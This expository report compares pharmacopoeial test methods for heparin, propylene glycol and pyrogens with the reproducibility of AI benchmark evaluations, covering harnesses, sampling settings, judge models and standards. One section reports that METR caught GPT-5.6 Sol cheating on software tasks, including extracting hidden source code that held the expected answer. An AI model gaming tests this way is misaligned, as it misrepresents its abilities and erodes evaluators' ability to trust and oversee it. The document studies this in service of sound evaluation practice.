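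Two techniques that weren't in the monographs revealed the contaminant. In an NMR spectrum, one group of hydrogen atoms gives a signal at about 2.04 parts per million in heparin and 2.15 in the contaminant, so an adulterated sample has an extra peak. In capillary electrophoresis, an electric field pulls molecules through a very thin tube, and the contaminant separates from heparin because it carries more charge. Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues (2008) worked out the contaminant's full structure in *Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a contaminant in heparin associated with adverse clinical events*.

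In April 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 81 reported deaths among patients who had shown signs of an allergic reaction or low blood pressure after receiving heparin. These reports don't prove that heparin caused each death, and the total depends on which dates and symptoms the agency includes. The FDA also said that contaminated heparin had reached at least 11 countries.

The FDA published both detection methods in early March 2008 and named the contaminant on 19 March. The United States Pharmacopeia made the methods official on 18 June, and the Ph. Eur. did so on 1 August. Both pharmacopoeias issued reference materials for the methods, including genuine heparin for comparing spectra and the contaminant for system suitability tests.

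The pharmacopoeias later replaced the clotting assay with tests of how strongly heparin blocks particular clotting enzymes. The Ph. Eur. has kept revising its heparin monographs, and its *New content, Issue 12.1* lists new versions of three of them for 1 January 2026.

### Poisoned syrups and the emergency route

Propylene glycol is a harmless solvent in many liquid medicines. Ethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze, and diethylene glycol are similar liquids that can destroy the kidneys. In 2022 and 2023, WHO issued a series of alerts about medicines in Africa and Asia that contained one or both. Propylene glycol adulterated with ethylene glycol led to more than 190 deaths in Indonesia, according to EDQM's *Ph. Eur. pre-publishes revised Propylene glycol monograph* (2023).

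The Ph. Eur. monograph on propylene glycol had no specific test for either poison, and its simple physical tests were poor substitutes. The refractive index, which measures how strongly a liquid bends light, must be between 1.431 and 1.433. Ethylene glycol passes, at about 1.432. The relative density must be no more than 1.040. Pure propylene glycol's is about 1.038 and ethylene glycol's about 1.115, so a mixture with roughly 2.5% ethylene glycol, about forty times the limit the Commission has now set, would still pass. The density test would detect a drum that contained mostly ethylene glycol, provided someone ran it.

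The new test, set out in the European Pharmacopoeia's *Propylene glycol* (2023), uses gas chromatography, which separates the components of a vaporised sample. The analyst dissolves 5.0 g of the sample in methanol, makes it up to 100 mL and compares it with a reference solution that contains 3.1 mg of ethylene glycol and 5.0 mg of diethylene glycol in the same volume. These amounts correspond exactly to the limits:

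3.1 mg / 5,000 mg = 620 parts per million of ethylene glycol

5.0 mg / 5,000 mg = 0.10% of diethylene glycol

Both solutions contain the same amount of a third substance, trichloroethanol. The analyst divides each poison's peak area by that of trichloroethanol, so small differences in the volume injected cancel out. The sample fails if either ratio is larger than in the reference solution. The system suitability test requires clearly separate peaks for ethylene glycol and propylene glycol. The method needs only laboratory reagents, so users didn't have to wait for EDQM to produce a reference standard.

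The Commission adopted the monograph in November 2023, and EDQM put it online on 6 December, seven months before its official publication in July 2024. This gave manufacturers an early warning and a method they could use at once. But the text didn't become binding until 1 January 2025, more than 13 months after the vote. The cannabis monograph took about as long by the normal route, so the emergency procedure got the text to manufacturers sooner without making it binding any sooner.

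The Commission could also have acted earlier. EDQM notes that users had already commented on a proposed test for the two glycols in Pharmeuropa 27.3. Judging by the numbering of later issues, that consultation took place in 2015, about eight years before the Commission adopted the test. The US FDA issued guidance in May 2023, six months before the Commission's vote. According to the trade site Qvents, the guidance set a limit of 0.10% for each glycol and told manufacturers to test samples from all containers. Testing only a pooled sample can miss one contaminated container. If one drum in 20 contains 1% diethylene glycol and the others none, a mixture of equal samples from all 20 contains 0.05% and passes.

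Other syrup ingredients have taken longer. In March 2024, the Commission asked its experts for a method for the sweeteners sorbitol and maltitol. EDQM's *New quantification method for suspected adulteration with ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol* (2025) announced drafts of four monographs, open for comment until the end of that year. Each draft has a section headed "Potential adulteration", with limits that apply throughout the supply chain. The General Notices allow such a section for substances that have been involved in an incident or are at risk of deliberate contamination, but no group of experts had proposed one before. In August 2026, European Pharmaceutical Review reported that the tests for sorbitol and maltitol were still planned. It also reported that a draft with the same limits for macrogols, another group of ingredients, was open for comment.

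### The slow replacement of the rabbit test

An official test can also stay in force long after experts have found its faults. The rabbit pyrogen test checks injectable medicines for pyrogens, contaminants that cause fever and, in severe cases, shock. The laboratory injects at least three rabbits with the medicine and measures their temperature for three hours. If one rabbit's temperature rises by 0.6 °C or more, the laboratory has to test more rabbits, up to 12 in all.

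The rabbit pyrogen test entered the Ph. Eur. in 1971. It doesn't measure the amount of contamination, has low sensitivity and includes no controls, according to EDQM's *European Pharmacopoeia strategy for phasing out the Rabbit Pyrogen Test* (2024). It can also miss contaminants because rabbits are insensitive to some bacterial substances that cause fever in people, as *Comparative profiling of selected pattern recognition receptor (PRR) pathways* explains.

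Laboratories have had two main alternatives. The bacterial endotoxins test, official since 1987, detects endotoxins, which come from the outer membrane of certain bacteria and are the most common pyrogens. It usually uses an extract of horseshoe crab blood and is very sensitive, but it misses other pyrogens. The monocyte-activation test, official since 2010, exposes human white blood cells to the medicine and measures the signalling proteins they release. It can detect both endotoxins and other pyrogens.

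The rabbit chapter already told users to switch to the monocyte-activation test wherever possible, once they had validated it for their product, but many didn't. Charton's *European Pharmacopoeia Approach to Testing for Pyrogenicity* cites a survey in which companies and testing institutes saw little incentive to change while a monograph still prescribed the rabbit test, and also mentioned the regulatory work involved. Because allowing a better method was not enough, the Commission made its five-year commitment in June 2021 to remove the rabbit test.

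Fifty of the 59 affected texts were individual monographs. In June 2024, the Commission adopted 57 revised texts and a new general chapter, 5.1.13, according to EDQM's *European Pharmacopoeia bids adieu to rabbit pyrogen test in its monographs* (2024). They applied from 1 July 2025, and the rabbit chapter was removed on 1 January 2026. The Commission kept its promise a few months early, but 15 years after the human-cell test became official.

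Under Chapter 5.1.13, the replacement for the rabbit test depends on whether the manufacturer can rule out pyrogens other than endotoxins in its product. If it can, the endotoxin test is enough. Otherwise, it needs the monocyte-activation test. A manufacturer that wrongly rules out other pyrogens will use the endotoxin test, which can't reveal the mistake because it doesn't detect them. Austria's medicines agency, BASG, has advised companies in its *Current issue of "RMS NEWS"* to remove the rabbit test from their dossiers and assess whether they need a replacement. Many pharmacopoeias outside Europe still require the rabbit test, and EDQM's press release put the number of rabbits used worldwide at about 400,000 a year.

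The Commission dropped two other animal tests at the same time, one on guinea pigs for histamine and one on cats for substances that lower blood pressure. Citeline's *EU Pharmacopoeia Meets New Milestone* quotes a strategy paper that called these tests non-specific and impossible to reproduce. Experts had already deleted the tests from some monographs because of the lack of positive batches, and the paper said that the remaining references to them gave some users "a false sense of safety".

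### How to show that a replacement is at least as good

Experts can validate a new test on samples prepared with known amounts of contamination. If they instead compare its results with those of an old test that is often wrong, a better test will disagree with the old one and appear to fail.

European researchers did this for several versions of the monocyte-activation test, and a US government committee on alternatives to animal tests, ICCVAM (2008), reviewed the results. Three laboratories tested ten injectable medicines to which the organisers had added endotoxin at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 endotoxin units (EU) per mL. A correct result was positive at 0.5 or above and negative below it. The organisers chose 0.5 because, in old data from 171 rabbits, half developed a fever at that level. They also sent the laboratories three other medicines to see how often the laboratories reached the same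 result.

| Version of the test | Contaminated samples detected | Samples below the threshold passed | Agreement across three laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cell line | 96% | 90% | 86% |
| Isolated white blood cells | 92% | 95% | 78% |
| Whole blood, interleukin-6 measured | 89% | 97% | 72% |
| Whole blood in tubes, interleukin-1β measured | 73% | 93% | 58% |

BioProcess International's *Detecting the broad spectrum of pyrogens* cites a study of 171 rabbits, which found that the rabbit test would detect 88% of contaminated samples (its sensitivity) but pass only 58% of acceptable ones (its specificity). The first three versions in the table did better on both measures, though the whole-blood test was only one percentage point more sensitive. The tube version missed more contamination than the rabbit test did. Its sensitivity rose to 99% when the researchers replaced the tubes with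 plates containing 96 small wells, so a written method has to specify even the container.

A new test should beat the old one by more than chance could explain. The cell-line version detected 85 of 89 contaminated samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 98%. The lower end is slightly above the rabbit test's 88%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 89 results came from only ten medicines and the rabbit figure is also an estimate.

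More seriously, the study used only endotoxin, which the horseshoe crab test could already detect, so it didn't show that human cells could replace rabbits for other pyrogens. Burgmaier, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap for one commercial kit in *Validation of the Monocyte Activation Test*. They tested several pyrogens on human cells, at or below concentrations that had caused fever in published rabbit studies. The kit detected peptidoglycan, a component of bacterial cell walls, at less than a fifth of the concentration used in rabbits. Some purchased pyrogens contained traces of endotoxin, which could have caused a positive result, so the researchers also tested endotoxin-free preparations of their own.

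This is good evidence that the kit is sensitive enough, but the researchers didn't run the two tests side by side, and most of them worked for companies that develop or use such tests. The FDA accepted the method for one product, but the United States Pharmacopeia has no chapter on it, so other companies still need a full validation in the United States. In Europe, they only have to show that the method works with their own product.

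The product check matters because a medicine can interfere with the test. Laboratories often dilute the sample to reduce interference, but too much dilution would hide a dangerous amount of pyrogen. The maximum dilution is

endotoxin limit / sensitivity of the test

For Burgmaier and colleagues' product, this was 2.5 / 0.05 = 50. They then added a known amount of pyrogen to the diluted medicine, and the amount the test measured had to be between 50% and 200% of the amount added. Laboratories have lacked common materials for such checks on pyrogens other than endotoxin. *An EDQM Update on Pyrogenicity in European Pharmacopoeia* (Buda, 2025) lists a project to establish Ph. Eur. reference reagents for these pyrogens.

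### Published tests and people who want to evade them

Contamination is harder to find when someone is trying to hide it. Anyone who wanted to dilute heparin with a cheaper material could read in the pharmacopoeia that the assay measured clotting, then look for another substance that delayed clotting. Publishing a test helps honest manufacturers check their products, but it also lets dishonest ones work out what the test doesn't check. Similarly, a public AI benchmark becomes less informative once models have been trained on its questions.

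Keeping official tests secret would cause worse problems. A manufacturer couldn't run the test before releasing a batch or challenge a wrong result. Outside experts couldn't find weaknesses during a public consultation, and countries would have no good reason to accept each other's verdicts. The test would also become less secret over time, because a supplier learns something about it whenever an authority rejects a batch.

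Authorities can publish their standards and still keep some of the advantage of secrecy by applying extra methods to randomly chosen batches. Suppose an authority checks 5% of batches with a method that would detect the adulterant. A supplier that adulterates 50 batches has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of being caught at least once. That is a strong deterrent, but on average the authority would first catch the supplier at the 20th adulterated batch, after patients might have received the first 19. To fail a batch officially, the authority would also need a method that other laboratories could repeat.

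A published test is most useful when evading it costs more than supplying the real substance. Experts can make fraud harder by combining tests that work on different principles, because a cheaper substitute must then pass all of them. Many materials delay clotting, for example, but far fewer have the same NMR spectrum as heparin. It also helps to compare samples broadly with genuine material rather than search for one known adulterant. The glycol test looks for specific adulterants, so it reliably detects ethylene and diethylene glycol but isn't designed to detect other cheap solvents that might be substituted.

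### How far the other safeguards work

Passing the listed tests doesn't make an adulterated medicine legal. Under the General Notices, an impurity the tests miss is still unacceptable if common sense and good pharmaceutical practice require its absence. Companies must also look for impurities specific to their own process. These rules let an authority act against contaminated heparin even if it has passed every test in the monograph. But a laboratory can't detect the contaminant from these rules alone, and a manufacturer deceived by its supplier may have no reason to look for it.

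Inspectors can find problems that no test of the finished product would reveal, such as missing records or an unchecked supplier. But the FDA had not inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient for Baxter's heparin, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. Even a proper inspection of the plant might have missed the fraud if it was committed earlier in the supply chain, in the many small workshops that processed pig intestines. Inspection works best when manufacturers can trace their materials to the source, which is difficult when the materials pass through several traders.

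Revising a test quickly can prevent a known fraud from happening again, but in both the heparin and glycol cases the revision began only after patients had died. The Ph. Eur.'s heparin tests became binding less than five months after the FDA named the contaminant, while the propylene glycol test took more than 13 months to become binding, even counting only from the vote. The Public Health Committee could have set an earlier date for the glycol test. Manufacturers needed time to set up the new method, but gas chromatography is a common technique and the poison was already known to be lethal.

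## Why evaluators of the same AI model report different results

AI evaluators have no binding pharmacopoeia requiring them to test the same way, and their scores also vary by chance. It helps to estimate the chance variation first, because it may be enough to explain why two evaluators' results differ.

### How much disagreement chance can explain

If a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, and a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

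√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 50% on 228 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/228) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43.5% to 56.5%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks. Keller, Steed and Bergman point out in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US government's AI testing centre, that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars.

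The formula overstates how much two evaluators' scores should differ by chance when they use the same 228 tasks, because the choice of tasks affects both scores in the same way. The remaining chance variation comes from randomness in the model's answers, the counterpart of s_r in a medicines laboratory. Suppose the model always solves 76 of the tasks, never solves 76, and solves each of the remaining 76 half the time. Only the last group varies between runs, so the standard deviation of the score is √(76 × 0.5 × 0.5)/228, or 1.9 points. The gap between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.9, or 2.7 points.

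Real models can be at least this inconsistent. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that had ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. One model solved 39 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the second model did the same with 45.

Small gaps between published scores are therefore hard to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark whose tasks a model carries out by typing commands, Anthropic reports 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the testing company Artificial Analysis reports 60%. If the benchmark behaved like the invented one above and each evaluator ran it once, chance could easily produce this 2.1-point gap. If each averaged ten runs, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 0.85 points, so a 2.1-point gap would suggest that they had tested the model differently. Readers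 can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many tasks and runs are behind each score.

### The model and its harness

A model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator tested. A developer may release several versions, and a company that hosts an open model may save memory by storing the model's internal numbers at lower precision, which can change its answers. With a closed model, evaluators depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, received two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one that presumably lacked some of the safeguards. Someone with an ordinary account might have tested a model that refused some tasks.

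The same model can score very differently with different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

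| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures were measured at different effort levels. The gap between harnesses was 36 points when both ran at maximum effort and 45 points when both ran at high effort. Effort strongly affected scores with the standard harness but hardly affected them with the other one. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

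The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had complained about the lack of these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to make sense of the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support its explanation.

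Both harnesses are valid, but a score from one shouldn't be compared with a score from the other. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

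### Cheating and the scorer

Evaluators can also agree on what a model did but disagree on how to count it. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

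| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. How cheating is counted also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, at 11.3 hours, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

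The figures differ so much partly because a time horizon is estimated from a curve of success against task length. In a simple version of the curve, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task's length. In an invented example, a model solves half of a set of eight-hour tasks, so the odds are even and its horizon is eight hours. If the evaluator reclassifies some cheating attempts and the success rate rises to 90%, the odds become nine to one and the horizon becomes 72 hours. Changing a few marks on the longest tasks can therefore move the estimate far beyond the length of any task in the test.

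Each of the three rules can skew the results. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

Two evaluators applying the same rule could still disagree if one detected more of the cheating. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, and an evaluator who saw only the final answers might have missed some cases. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

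### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest equivalent to a collaborative study of AI testing is a series of exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the network's three published exercises: a pilot from November 2024 and larger exercises from February and July 2025. They found no later exercises.

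In the pilot, institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason before answering. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

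Chance can't explain a spread of 6.5 points. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of each score was less than one point. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong if the evaluator cuts it off too early or the software can't find its answer. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

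When the three institutes aligned their methods, the variance between their results fell from about 11.5 to 0.8 squared percentage points, a reduction of 93%. For bevacizumab, a common standard achieved a reduction of about 80%. But three institutes are too few for a precise estimate, and each knew the others' results. People who search for errors until their results agree may stop before they find an error they share. The network discussed registering the method before testing as a safeguard.

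The institutes deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Their scores, which combine precision and recall, differed more than their final GSM8K scores.

| Institute | Instructions | Worked examples | Reasoning before answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic | None | No | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Basic | Four | No | 77.5% |
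| US | Detailed | None | Yes | 82.7% |

None of these scores is an error. The American institute had spent extra time improving its prompt, so its score shows what the model can do when the user puts in some effort. The British score is probably closer to what someone would get by asking without refining the prompt. Averaging the three scores would give a number that describes neither situation.

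### Who marks the answers, and in which language

The February 2025 exercise examined whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override the model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Staff at each institute then judged the answers in the languages they knew.

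This design makes differences between languages hard to explain. Kenya's institute marked the Kiswahili answers, and France's marked the French ones. If a model scored worse in Kiswahili than in French, its safeguards might be weaker in Kiswahili, the translation might be poorer, or the Kenyan markers might be stricter. Vij and colleagues report that markers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and that most languages had few reviewers. To separate these effects, at least two institutes would have to mark the same answers, as laboratories in a collaborative study test the same sample.

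The network did a little of this in July 2025, in an exercise on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud or could lead the agent to leak private information. The larger agent behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. The standard error for one language is about 4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced this range.

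The institutes also had two other models judge the agents' behaviour, and compared their verdicts with those of people. One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges tended to be more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. The direction of the errors affects the overall score, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that disagrees with people on 20% of tasks raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points if it is always too lenient, but doesn't change it if it errs equally in both directions.

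Some of the disagreements came from gaps in the rules. In several cases an agent started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. People failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. A written rule could settle such cases. Other disagreements came from mistakes, as when the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

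The same results can produce different pass rates, depending on which answers are counted. Seah and colleagues give the larger agent's pass rate in English as 57.1% in one appendix and 60% in another, without explaining the difference. One appendix may include answers that the markers couldn't classify, while the other leaves them out. If the agent passed 89 of 156 tasks, its pass rate would be 57.1%, but leaving out eight unclassified answers would raise it to 60%.

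### Settings, budgets and attempts

Another part of the exercise tested how much an agent's score depends on its settings. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, which the report calls E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges. All three started with the same tools, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), then changed one setting at a time.

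The choice of benchmark affected scores most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the challenges in Intercode and 10.5% of those in Cybench, although both test hacking skills. Its Intercode score fell to about 62% with extra instructions to reason step by step, but across all the runs the prompt had no statistically significant effect. Removing one of the tools also usually made little difference, because the agents found workarounds, such as running the missing program from inside another one.

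When the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%, while Model F's barely changed. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, but its detailed analyses match this version.) Model F was probably less affected because two other settings, top-p and top-k, already prevented it from choosing very unlikely words. A test method would therefore need to specify these settings as well as the temperature, much as a method for the fever test has to specify the container.

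Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes for Model E on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in 81% of its failed attempts. The model had been repeating itself. The results levelled off before a million tokens, so two evaluators with limits of two and five million would probably have reported similar scores, but with much lower limits they might not have. More capable models may make better use of extra tokens, so evaluators can't assume that the same limit will always be enough.

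The number of attempts can change what a score means. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, an evaluator who averages ten attempts will give it a score of about 30%. An evaluator who counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will record a success about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The average is more useful to someone who needs a reliable assistant, but an attacker may need only one success, so the 97% figure can be more relevant to security.

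Faults in the test environment also affected the two models unequally. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed one task on all ten attempts, apparently because the test machine couldn't reach a file on the internet. An evaluator with a working connection might have recorded some successes on that task.

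This exercise is better evidence of the effect of settings than of reproducibility between institutes. To measure reproducibility, many institutes would have to run the same test independently and compare their scores before correcting anything, as the three institutes did on a small scale in the pilot.

### Which differences a common method could remove

A written method could have prevented the GSM8K discrepancy by specifying the length limit and how to extract an answer. It could also specify the sampling settings, how to treat unclassifiable answers, and the number of runs. Requiring enough runs would keep random variation small, though it wouldn't eliminate it. The network's guidance now covers comparability in both producing and marking answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

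Evaluators would still need shared materials to check that they had followed the method. If Singapore's institute had first run a model with an agreed GSM8K score of about 96%, its result of 89.9% would have revealed a fault before the institute tested anything new. Evaluators could check markers using recorded attempts with agreed verdicts, including hard-to-judge cases in which an agent starts a harmful task and then stops.

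Correcting scores with a reference model, as laboratories correct assay results with a reference standard, would be much harder because the same fault can affect two models differently. An evaluator who set the temperature too high and used Model F as the reference would see nothing wrong but would report too low a score for Model E. Better memory also helped models unequally. At maximum effort, it multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra's by 1.6, though on different sets of games.

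Some disagreements would remain even if every evaluator worked perfectly, because their tests measure different things. Astra's 99.9% would still be true even if a rule made everyone use ARC Prize's standard harness. ARC Prize will publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses, much as WHO gives golimumab a separate value for each activity. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also need labels, because a company that wants honest work from the model has reason to look at a different figure than a security team worried about what the model will do to pass a test.

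## Written test methods for AI and their legal force

The three institutes that tested Llama 3.1 on GSM8K had no written method that set a maximum length for the model's answers. Governments and standards bodies have since published a lot of guidance on AI testing, but most of it lets evaluators choose and record their own settings, including the maximum answer length. A monograph would specify the same settings for everyone.

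Documents about testing can standardize different things. A process standard sets out steps to follow, such as deciding what a test is for before choosing a benchmark. A reporting standard lists what an evaluator must disclose. A test method describes the test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and may include a pass/fail limit. Two evaluators could follow the same process and reporting standards and still get scores 20 points apart, though their reports should help readers find out why.

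### What the government institutes have agreed

In February 2026, the international network of government AI institutes published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should state the uncertainty in their results and explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test. They had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, or what to measure first when money is short. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute and home of the network's American member, called the consensus preliminary in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

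In July, the network, now called NAAIMES, followed this with detailed advice for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers existing benchmarks that software can mark automatically. It does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or how to interpret the results. UK AISI says the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

Evaluators still have a lot of freedom, for example in how they divide up a benchmark. An evaluator who adjusts a prompt until a model does well on certain tasks shouldn't report the score on those tasks. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the set-up and keeping 20–30% for the final score. If a benchmark has no official split, evaluators make their own and document it.

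Suppose two evaluators do this with a benchmark of 228 tasks, and each randomly chooses a quarter of them, 57 tasks, for the final score. The model always solves half of the 228 tasks and never solves the others. The gap between the evaluators' scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, even though both had followed the advice. A test method could remove this difference by specifying which 57 tasks to use.

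NAAIMES also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large discrepancy. Such a comparison might have alerted Singapore's institute to the fault behind its 89.9%. But the developer may have used a different harness, and it benefits from a high score, so its figure is a much weaker check than an official reference standard.

### NIST's guidance and draft standards

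The network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network's July document still cited the initial draft.

Some commenters asked for stricter requirements. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The university's researchers found that the models' accuracy had risen steadily while their reliability had barely improved, and they wanted NIST to require repeated runs instead of treating them as an optional setting.

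A test method that reports only the average score can't distinguish a model that always fails the same tenth of tasks from one that has a 90% chance of solving any task. Both solve 90% of tasks on average. But if each task were run five times, the first model would solve 90% of the tasks all five times, while the second would solve only about 59% all five times (0.9⁵).

NIST is also trying to speed up the writing of formal standards. An agency can publish a guideline by itself, but a formal standard needs consensus and a recognised body's approval. NIST therefore writes a "zero draft" and offers it to such a body as a starting point. NIST's *Outline* for the draft on AI testing names INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, as the recipient. NIST describes the planned text as an overarching framework to help people design their own tests. It was still an outline in August 2026, while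 a companion draft on documenting models and datasets was already open for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) says the companion draft includes templates, which would make it a reporting standard.

Another draft from that month, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has a similar purpose. It presents a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals, so two companies could follow it and end up with completely different tests.

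NIST does run some fixed tests itself. In July it launched a programme (NIST, 2026) in which developers submit models and NIST tests them on data the developers can't see, using the same metrics and scoring for everyone. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. Taking part is voluntary. NIST plans to publish scores with their uncertainty but has not announced a pass mark.

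### International standards and AILuminate

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have a joint committee on AI. One of its specifications (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. It mainly sets out a process, in which the tester identifies a system's risks and then chooses suitable tests. According to a summary by the AI Standards Hub, a separate specification on quality evaluation gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary with the system.

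ISO/IEC 42119-8, a specification now in preparation, may go further. It covers systems that answer written prompts with text, and a working group has prepared a draft, according to ISO/IEC. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* says that Singapore proposed the specification to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Grading may take longer, since the report that ISO/IEC (2026) published in July only examines whether it is feasible to grade systems differently according to their complexity and use.

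The closest thing to a complete test method is AILuminate, from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. It tests whether chatbots respond safely to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of specially trained models marks the answers, and MLCommons publishes an overall grade and one for each hazard.

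AILuminate's top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, and its other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system. On 12,000 prompts, 0.1% is 12 answers. If the marking models wrongly flagged one safe answer in every thousand, even a perfectly safe chatbot would typically miss the top grade or only just reach it. The marking models therefore have to be accurate enough for the 0.1% limit, much as a titration has to be precise enough for limits of 99.0% and 101.0%.

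MLCommons can publish a poor grade, but it can't keep a chatbot off the market. Its methods could gain influence through formal standards, since MLCommons is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8.

### What legal force means in Europe

Unlike the law on medicines, the EU's AI Act relies mostly on harmonised standards, which are voluntary. The European Commission requests these from the European standards bodies, and a standard takes legal effect when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

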